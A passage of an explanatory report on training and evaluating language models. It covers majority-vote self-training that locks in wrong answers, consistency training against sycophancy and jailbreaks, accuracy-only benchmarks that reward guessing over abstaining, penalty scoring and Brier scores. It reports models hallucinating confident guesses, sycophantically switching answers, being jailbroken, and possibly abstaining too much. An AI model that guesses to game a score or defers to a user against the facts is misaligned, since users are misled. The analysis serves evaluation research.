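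The correct-answer extinction window is the period before a wrong answer takes over. On the MATH-500 questions that ended up degraded or always wrong for Llama, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. The fall to near zero is partly a result of selecting questions by how they ended. The 58% is more surprising, because it means that training at first rewarded the right answer on many of these questions.

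Their warning sign is the flip rate, the fraction of recent rounds in which the winning answer changed. A high flip rate means two or more answers are still competing, and a fall means one of them has won. In the same run, the right answer fell from 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high to 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. Developers can calculate the flip rate without an answer key, but it falls in the same way whether the winning answer is right or wrong.

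### Predicting which answer wins

The right answer can start as the most common and still lose, because each vote uses a limited number of samples. In the 45/35/20 example, the less popular of the two main answers would win a vote of 16 samples about a third of the time, and a vote of 64 nearly a fifth of the time. If the runner-up wins a few early votes by chance, it can become the more common answer, and from then on the updates favour it.

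Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability of this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the starting probabilities of the two leading answers, η the size of each update and σ a constant that measures the noise in the votes. In the simplest case, where an update to one answer affects the others only by changing their shares,

chance that the runner-up wins = 1 − Φ( ln(p₁/p₂) ÷ (σ√η) ),

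where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The chance is one half if the two answers start level, and it shrinks as the gap between them grows.

In one simulation, a question has ten options and each vote uses eight samples. The initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, updates a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, because the outcome would depend on more votes, which favours the leader. Smaller updates therefore make the outcome more predictable, which helps if the right answer starts ahead and hurts otherwise.

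Real models are more complicated because the answers share parameters. Making option E less likely might also make option B less likely without affecting option D. Because of this effect, which Hwang and colleagues call spillover, an answer that starts slightly ahead can still be likely to lose. When they ignored spillover, the formula fitted real training only if they treated the updates as 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

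The researchers tested the full theory on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, using three models from two families. They fixed their predictions before training began, and these predictions beat a standard statistical model that they fitted to the actual outcomes afterwards. In the runs that continued for 300 updates, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them.

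The theory covers single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Nobody has shown that the same formula applies to maths problems that take pages of reasoning, where the model can reach each answer in many ways. The formula also predicts only which answer the model will settle on, so a developer still needs an answer key to check whether that answer is right.

### Why wrong labels often do little harm

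Wilson and colleagues point out that in the original TTRL work, accuracy after training exceeded the accuracy of a majority vote before training. This could not happen if majority voting only made each question's leading answer more common. In their own experiments, the majority answer to questions the model had not trained on also changed from wrong to right about three times as often as expected by chance. Training on some questions must therefore improve the model's answers to others.

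In their explanation, each question in a batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pushes. At normal batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own push. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of the wrong labels in a batch depends on whether they push the same way.

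If 100 wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined push is only about 10 times as large as a single label's, compared with 100 times if they all push in the same direction. Correct labels tend to share a direction, perhaps because they all reinforce sound reasoning. In a large enough batch, they outweigh unrelated errors even when most labels are wrong.

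Wilson and colleagues checked this on five models with up to 8 billion parameters by comparing each model's update from majority-vote labels with its update from an answer key on the same responses. After a correction for sampling noise, which can push estimates slightly above 1, the cosines between the two updates were between 0.997 and 1.013, where 1 means the same direction. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

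The pattern of errors in the rewards mattered more than their number. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random made the update smaller but kept its direction. Reversing the same share for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones made the update lose that direction, because these errors consistently favoured shorter responses.

This result has limits, some of which the paper states. It concerns the direction of single updates, and small differences can add up over a whole run. Training on the answer key still ended with a correct majority on more questions, while majority voting mostly made single answers match the majority. The comparison also omits questions on which the key gives every response the same reward, because the key provides no update to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of the 256 questions in a batch. Some of these may be the most harmful ones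 for majority voting, because when all 16 answers are wrong, the majority label must be wrong too.

Mehrish and Vascon give a different reason why a wrong majority can leave some useful signal. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Four answers share the same mistake, two are right, and the other ten are wrong in ten different ways. Majority voting rewards the four and gives nothing to the other 12. Six of these rewards are wrong, but the ten scattered errors correctly get zero, so 10 of the 16 rewards match what an answer key would give. In the 45/35/20 example, only about 20% match, because most of the answers are either the popular mistake or the right answer.

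This argument is incomplete. The two right answers also get zero, so training makes the right answer to that question less likely, along with the scattered errors. Any benefit has to come from other questions, for example if scattered errors tend to come from careless working that also causes errors elsewhere. Yang and colleagues think that the pull towards agreement outweighs this benefit and is a major reason why training levels off early.

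### When each result applies

The optimistic and pessimistic findings mostly come from different conditions. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 questions for each update from a large and varied set. In their data, the shared signal began to dominate at roughly 50 questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a model that trains on it meets the same ones repeatedly, and any error on a question has many chances to build up. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in this situation, among others.

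The other situation is when a model makes related errors on many questions, for example because of a widespread misconception. Answering 0 to everything is the extreme case, because training on any question then reinforces the same habit. Related errors like these add up across a batch, unlike an error the model repeats on a single question. The finance questions in the Vanguard study might still be a bad fit for majority voting, since models repeated about 60% of their errors there.

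Majority voting is therefore most promising when the model is already right more often than wrong, there are many varied questions, and the model's mistakes have little in common. A developer can check the first condition by comparing a sample of majority answers with an answer key. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how often much larger models meet these conditions.

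### Attempts to repair the method

Several groups have tried to keep the gains and prevent the lock-in. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes before one answer dominates. It reduces the reward when the label keeps changing, gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on questions that were once contested but now look settled. Compared with plain majority voting, it raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the share of degraded questions fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

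The headline result, a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, is less impressive than it sounds because the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1% on a 30-question test, a gain of between two and three questions.

Yang and colleagues instead give less weight to questions on which a model's answers have become nearly identical. Together with a vote that takes the model's confidence into account, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.6% to 53.3%. The weight falls whether the model agrees on a right answer or a wrong one, but the model loses little from training less on questions it always gets right.

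Other fixes use more than vote counts. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards responses whose intermediate steps point to their final answer, because steps in wrong responses more often point to a different answer. On MATH-500, this beat majority voting by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which is one or two questions.

Mehrish and Vascon compare the reasoning behind matching answers and give more weight to confident responses. Their analysis shows how hard it is for a minority to win. If m responses share a wrong answer and n share the right one, then without the confidence weights the right answer wins only if its responses resemble one another more than the wrong ones do by a factor of

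(m − 1) ÷ (n − 1).

With 24 wrong and 8 right, the factor is 23/7, or about 3.3. Similarity alone will rarely be enough, but the factor falls if the right responses are also more confident and rises if the model is confident in its mistakes. CoRE gained 21.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. It did up to 7.5 points better than majority voting on some combinations and worse on others.

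Before applying majority-vote reward, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with worked reasoning that led to correct answers. The reward then improved the model, which it had previously failed to do. Training on the solutions without the reasoning did not help. An extra stage of training on 52 billion tokens of maths text made the gains larger. This is the most substantial of these fixes, but it supplies outside knowledge of what is correct, which majority voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

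### Training on correctness also narrows answers

Training against an answer key prevents a model from settling on a wrong answer, but it can also make the model's answers less varied. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better when they had one attempt at each problem. When both had very many attempts, the original models solved more problems at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

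Training can have this effect without making any solution noticeably worse. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. It then has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Now suppose training on easier problems strengthens the usual methods and makes the unusual method this problem needs ten times rarer. Accuracy on the problem falls by less than one percentage point, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls to 23%. Training with an answer key can't correct this if the model never solves the problem during training, because every response then gets zero, leaving nothing to reinforce.

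Wen and colleagues replied, also in 2025, that counting right answers over many attempts overstates how well the original models reason. A model that tries hundreds of times can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage across many attempts.

Rahman and colleagues provide some further evidence for the same view. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an answer key on only eight maths problems and measured it when its training reward levelled off. On MATH-500, its accuracy on single attempts had risen by 29.7 percentage points, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts had risen by only 2.6. It seems to have become more consistent on problems it could already solve. On AIME 2024, however, the corresponding gains were 7.3 and 16.7 points, so it was also solving problems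 it had previously failed in all 16 attempts. The AIME result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, whose reversal appears at much larger numbers of attempts.

Narrowing matters more when a problem has several right answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as listing all the three-dimensional structures that fit a set of observations, and scored models on the average share of valid solutions they found. After majority-vote training, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B both scored 9% on the structure task, and neither score varied over five training runs. One would expect this if each model had settled on a single valid solution per problem. The models' individual answers were almost always correct, so both models would have scored close to perfect on an evaluation of accuracy and run-to-run consistency.

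*MS-TTRL* tries to fix this by having the model check each distinct answer against the problem instead of counting votes, and by giving larger rewards to rare answers that pass. With this method, Qwen3-8B found 57% of the valid structures, compared with 55% for a version that used an answer key and a similar bonus for rare answers. On a set of maths problems with several solutions, self-checking raised the share of solutions found from 34% to 44%, but the model had found more than that before any training. Like other AI judges, the model may also approve its own misconceptions.

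### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency is easier to defend as a training target when prompts differ only in ways that should not affect the answer. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a factual question, the facts stay the same, so a model that switches to B is being sycophantic.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to be consistent. The simpler method, taken from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, records the model's answer to a plain question, then adds a distracting cue to the question and trains the model to give the same answer. The other trains the model's internal activity, rather than its written answer, to stay the same when the cue is added. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic by about the same amount. The first worked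 better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a forbidden request in text designed to get round a model's rules.

Neither method needs an answer key, and because the model generates its own targets, they don't go out of date as a fixed set of example answers can. But the training teaches the model to repeat its own answer to the plain question. If that answer was wrong, the model learns to give it whatever the user says, even when the user tries to correct it.

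Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on its own, 60% when a user suggests a wrong answer and 95% when a user suggests the right one. After perfectly successful consistency training, it would get 80% in all three cases. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often users' suggestions are right. If they are right half the time, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80%. If they are right 90% of the time, it falls from 91.5% to 80%. Accuracy stays the same when about 57% of suggestions are right.

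A user's opinion is therefore sometimes relevant. A doctor's suggestion about a diagnosis is evidence, and a model that ignored it would be more consistent but less accurate. Jailbreak text is more clearly irrelevant, because putting a dangerous request inside a story gives the model no reason to think the request is safe.

If developers record the plain answers once, before training, the errors don't grow from one round to the next as they can under majority voting, where a popular mistake can gain votes. Where an answer key exists, developers can also check the plain answers against it, remove the wrong ones from the training targets, and train the model to be consistent only where it was already right.

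## Grading by accuracy alone and the incentive to guess

An answer key stops a benchmark from rewarding a popular mistake, but grading by accuracy alone encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The same researchers added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

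### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. If the model doesn't have the information, guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining (declining to answer) always scores zero. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guessed would score about 27 points and state about 9,973 false birthdays.

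Under accuracy grading, an abstention always scores 0, while a guess scores either 1 or 0. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because some searches find nothing and the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains.

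| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The guessing model scores four points higher on accuracy, but more than a third of its answers are false, so a user who can't tell which answers are guesses would probably prefer the other model.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first gave the models only the questions, then added a statement that only right answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure.

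| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the added statement, the older o4-mini has higher accuracy even though it makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's figures from the GPT-5 system card (the document a developer publishes about how it tested a model) are somewhat different but follow the same pattern. In those figures, o4-mini gets 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong.

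Once both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra ones were right.

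Most well-known benchmarks reward guessing in this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

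Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers picked them from leaderboards that were popular in mid-2025. One exception outside the sample is BBQ, a test of social bias. It includes many questions where the correct answer is that nobody can know, such as which of two people seen running from an explosion planted the bomb. AI judges can make the problem worse because they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which increases the reward for bluffing.

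### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

The usual remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

A model that is 60% sure of an answer should therefore behave differently under different penalties:

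| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The row with no penalty is ordinary accuracy. Turning the formula round gives L = t/(1 − t), so an evaluator who wants answers only when the model is more than 90% sure has to charge 9 points for an error. (The preprint suggests 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

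Evaluators can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and an error scores 0. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of its answer should abstain, because answering would score only 0.6 on average. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the two systems always rank models in the same order.

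Exam boards have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, and earlier versions of the American SAT. A small penalty is enough to make blind guessing worthless. On a one-point question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five, so a quarter-point penalty brings its expected score to zero. A student who can rule out one option should still guess. Discouraging an answer that is 60% likely to be right takes a penalty of more than 1.5 points.

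When an exam penalises wrong answers, students usually know before they start, but most AI benchmarks that penalise errors have not told the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. They call this an open rubric, and a question that leaves the scoring unstated has a closed rubric.

### Answering only when two responses agree

The *Nature* experiment tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations that relies on consistency. A model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

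Kalai and colleagues applied this filter to four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The baseline was the average score of the same two responses without the filter. The table shows results without the filter, then with it, when the questions didn't mention the scoring. The last column is accuracy minus the penalised score, which equals the error rate when L = 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with L = 1 | Wrong answers |
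|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 30% → 20% |

The filter lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their penalised scores, which deduct a point for each error. A developer would therefore adopt or reject the filter depending on which measure they used.

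The filter can improve the score even when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1. With Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 10 percentage points of right answers and 19 of wrong ones, so it improves the score if the penalty is more than about 0.5. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.4.

Accuracy fell because the model gets some questions right on one attempt and wrong on another. We can calculate the effect for the two questions from the section on voting, each of which the model answers correctly 35% of the time. On one, it gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, and on the other, its errors are scattered over 13 answers. The chance that two attempts both give a particular answer is the square of that answer's probability.

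| After the filter | Popular wrong answer | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 12% | 12% |
| Gives a wrong answer | 21% | 3% |
| Abstains | 67% | 85% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 37% | 79% |

On the question with scattered errors, answers that pass the filter are much more trustworthy than a single attempt, but on the other question they are hardly better. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the filter would have no effect.

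The preprint has an example of each kind. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and the filter would probably catch errors like these. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although there is only one D. If it gave each of these answers half the time, two attempts would agree on a wrong number half the time.

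In the experiment, about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the filter, compared with about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. One possible reason is that Claude left about a third of the questions unanswered even without the filter, while the others left 7% or fewer. It may already have been leaving out many of its less certain guesses, which would leave mostly errors that it repeats. Even with the filter, more than a third of Claude's answers were wrong.

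### When the question states the scoring

The researchers then repeated the test with open rubrics, telling the models in each question either how much credit an abstention would earn or that only right answers counted. The filter again raised every model's penalised score, and this time accuracy rose too.

| Model | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with L = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
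| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The accuracy column needs care because its method is different. When abstaining earned nothing and the model's two responses disagreed, Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better one instead of abstaining. This would probably have helped accuracy under a closed rubric too. The result therefore shows that when the scoring is stated, the second response can be used either to abstain or to choose a better answer, depending on which scores higher, so a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to reduce errors. It doesn't show that stating the scoring makes abstention good for accuracy.

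The method also takes more work, since it needs two responses and a judgement for each question. The researchers didn't adjust for this extra work or try to compare the four models fairly with one another.

Stating the penalty raised scores even without the filter. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about the same gain as from the filter alone. GPT-5 gained 0.13 from the stated penalty and 0.23 from the filter alone.

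But the models still answered too often when errors were heavily penalised. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the filter, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the stated penalty made answering worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% sure. Models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Even when an open rubric states the penalty, a model still has to judge how likely it is to be right.

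### Whether leaderboards cause the guessing

The experiment shows that grading by accuracy rewards guessing and can therefore make a useful method look harmful. It doesn't show that any developer rejected such a method because of a leaderboard, or trained a particular model to guess. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data and architectures. Their claim is plausible, and three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't measure it. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

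GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument, because OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Developers evidently respond to other pressures too, since hallucination rates have fallen a lot since the early models, as the paper acknowledges, during years when most benchmarks rewarded guessing.

Models also guess before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if everything in the text is true. A model that gave high probability to true statements and low probability to false ones could be used to sort one from the other, so producing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting them. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but hard for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right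 one.

Under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on facts such as birthdays should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. On this account, hallucinations arise in pretraining, and grading by accuracy alone gives developers less reason to remove them in later training.

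Training may encourage guessing more directly than leaderboards do. If reinforcement learning with an answer key rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, the reward used to update the model favors guessing. The *Nature* experiment didn't train any models, so it couldn't measure the size of this effect.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Some evaluations now penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

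Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same rule in a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions on subjects including law, health and software. Scores run from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the preprint in explaining why the benchmark penalises wrong guesses.

The choice of scoring changed the ranking in the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, announced in November 2025. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the penalised score because it made fewer errors. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth on the penalised score.

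It still matters for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, has different leaders on each of its three measures:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

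Claude Fable 5.1 comes third on net score, with 46, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. It got 68% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if errors do no harm, and Carbon is better if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

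The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 69%, even though it gets only 22% of all questions wrong. A model that never answered would have a perfect rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

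Kalai and colleagues worry that separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. One popular leaderboard, from Artificial Analysis, has moved in the direction they want. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 as one of the nine evaluations in the headline index, so unwarranted guesses can now lower a model's overall ranking.

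### Objections to penalising errors

Users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so an open rubric tests models under unusual conditions. Kalai and colleagues accept this and note that closed rubrics are more realistic. They compare models to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are taking an exam. The comparison supports telling a model when wrong answers carry no penalty. It doesn't show that a model that follows a stated threshold will choose a sensible threshold when a user asks a medical question without stating one. A closed test with different penalties for different subjects could check that, if its designers could agree on how bad each error is.

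That agreement is hard to reach, which leads to the complaint that penalties are arbitrary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A general benchmark has no figures from which to calculate a penalty, but a business sometimes does. If a correct refund decision saves an airline $5 of staff time, a wrong one costs it $20, and abstaining passes the case to an employee at no gain or loss, then L is 4 and the agent should decide only when it is more than 80% sure.

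The preprint replies that an arbitrary penalty is fair as long as the question states it. If the penalty is unstated, a model that answers when it is at least 50% sure will tend to do well if the evaluator deducts 1 point for an error and badly if the evaluator deducts 3. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best under both because it can adjust how sure it must be before answering. The size of the penalty also matters less in some comparisons than in others. On the closed-rubric figures for SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08, so almost any evaluator who thinks errors are worse than abstentions would prefer it. The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon depends much more on the penalty.

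Penalties could also make models too cautious. A model that refuses every question is perfectly consistent and makes no errors, but it is useless. It scores zero at any penalty, so it beats any model with a negative score. Evaluators risk rewarding this behaviour if they look only at error rates or use only a high penalty. Testing at several stated penalties, including zero, exposes a model that abstains too much, because it misses points on questions it should have answered. So far the evidence suggests the opposite problem, at least for the four models in the *Nature* experiment, which answered too often at high penalties.

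Some tasks call for guessing. Artificial Analysis says that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might not work are useful when someone is coding a new feature. A low penalty is appropriate when a programmer can test each attempt, because a failed one does little harm. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties even to SWE-bench. These penalties make more sense for programs whose faults the tests might miss.

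A score with only three outcomes also can't record how confident an answer was. "I would guess 1917, but check it" is more useful than either "1917" or "I don't know", but the benchmark has to count it as one of those two. An abstention also doesn't show whether the model was 10% or 70% sure. If the model instead gave its answer with a probability of 60%, a user who needed to be 50% sure could act on it, and one who needed to be 75% sure could look it up.

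## Scoring a model's stated confidence

When a model gives a probability with each answer, users can decide how much confidence they require before relying on it. Evaluators can score these probabilities so that a model does best, on average, by reporting its true confidence. But the usual score is perfect for a model that gets every answer wrong and gives each a zero probability of being correct, so it can't replace a score for correctness.

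### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is the best score. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

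Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score, which appeared earlier as a measure of forecasts, combines the two. Let q be the stated confidence and y the result, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

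Brier score = average of (q − y)²,

and lower is better.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. All three get the same 60 right, 45 easy and 15 hard, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Model | Confidence when easy | Confidence when hard | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Informed | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
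| Overconfident | 100% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same percentage, so a user can't tell which answers to check, and changing that percentage wouldn't help. The overconfident model ranks the answers as well as the informed model does, even though its percentages are far too high. A user could still send its 80% answers to a person to check, and someone with an answer key could correct the percentages by reading 100% as 90% and 80% as 30%.

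Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coding agent flags possible bugs and is about 70% confident in every flag. Even if 70% of the flags are right, the confidence scores don't help reviewers tell which ones to trust.

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, then

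expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. For a model that is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Absolute error, the measure that Maher used against Joyce's argument, isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that is 70% sure of an answer has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it scores better by exaggerating.

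### What goes into a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group k contain a share wₖ of all answers, with stated confidence qₖ and accuracy oₖ, and let a be the overall accuracy. By the algebra above, the average squared error within a group is (qₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaged over the groups, oₖ(1 − oₖ) equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of oₖ. So

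Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is calibration error. The second is resolution, which is larger when accuracy varies more across levels of stated confidence. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

All three models in the example have a base-rate uncertainty of 0.24. The constant model has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score stays at 0.24. Resolution takes 0.09 off the informed model's score. The overconfident model has the same resolution, but its calibration error adds 0.13.

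A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning. But this forecast doesn't help anyone decide on which days to carry an umbrella.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model that they had trained only to answer correctly. It stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question in every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it got about 90% right, so it looked well calibrated. On harder tests, it was badly overconfident.

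### Perfect scores for failure

Base-rate uncertainty is zero for a model that is always right or always wrong. An agent that fails every task and always reports zero confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0. Its reports are accurate, and a user who read them would know not to rely on it, but the agent is useless for those tasks.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. If a model always states its true average accuracy, improving from 10% to 50% right makes its Brier score worse, from 0.09 to 0.25. Outcome consistency penalises the same improvement. Forecasters often adjust for the base rate by calculating

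1 − Brier score ÷ a(1 − a),

which is 0 for the constant model, 0.375 for the informed one and −0.17 for the overconfident one. The agent that always fails gets no value, because the formula divides zero by zero.

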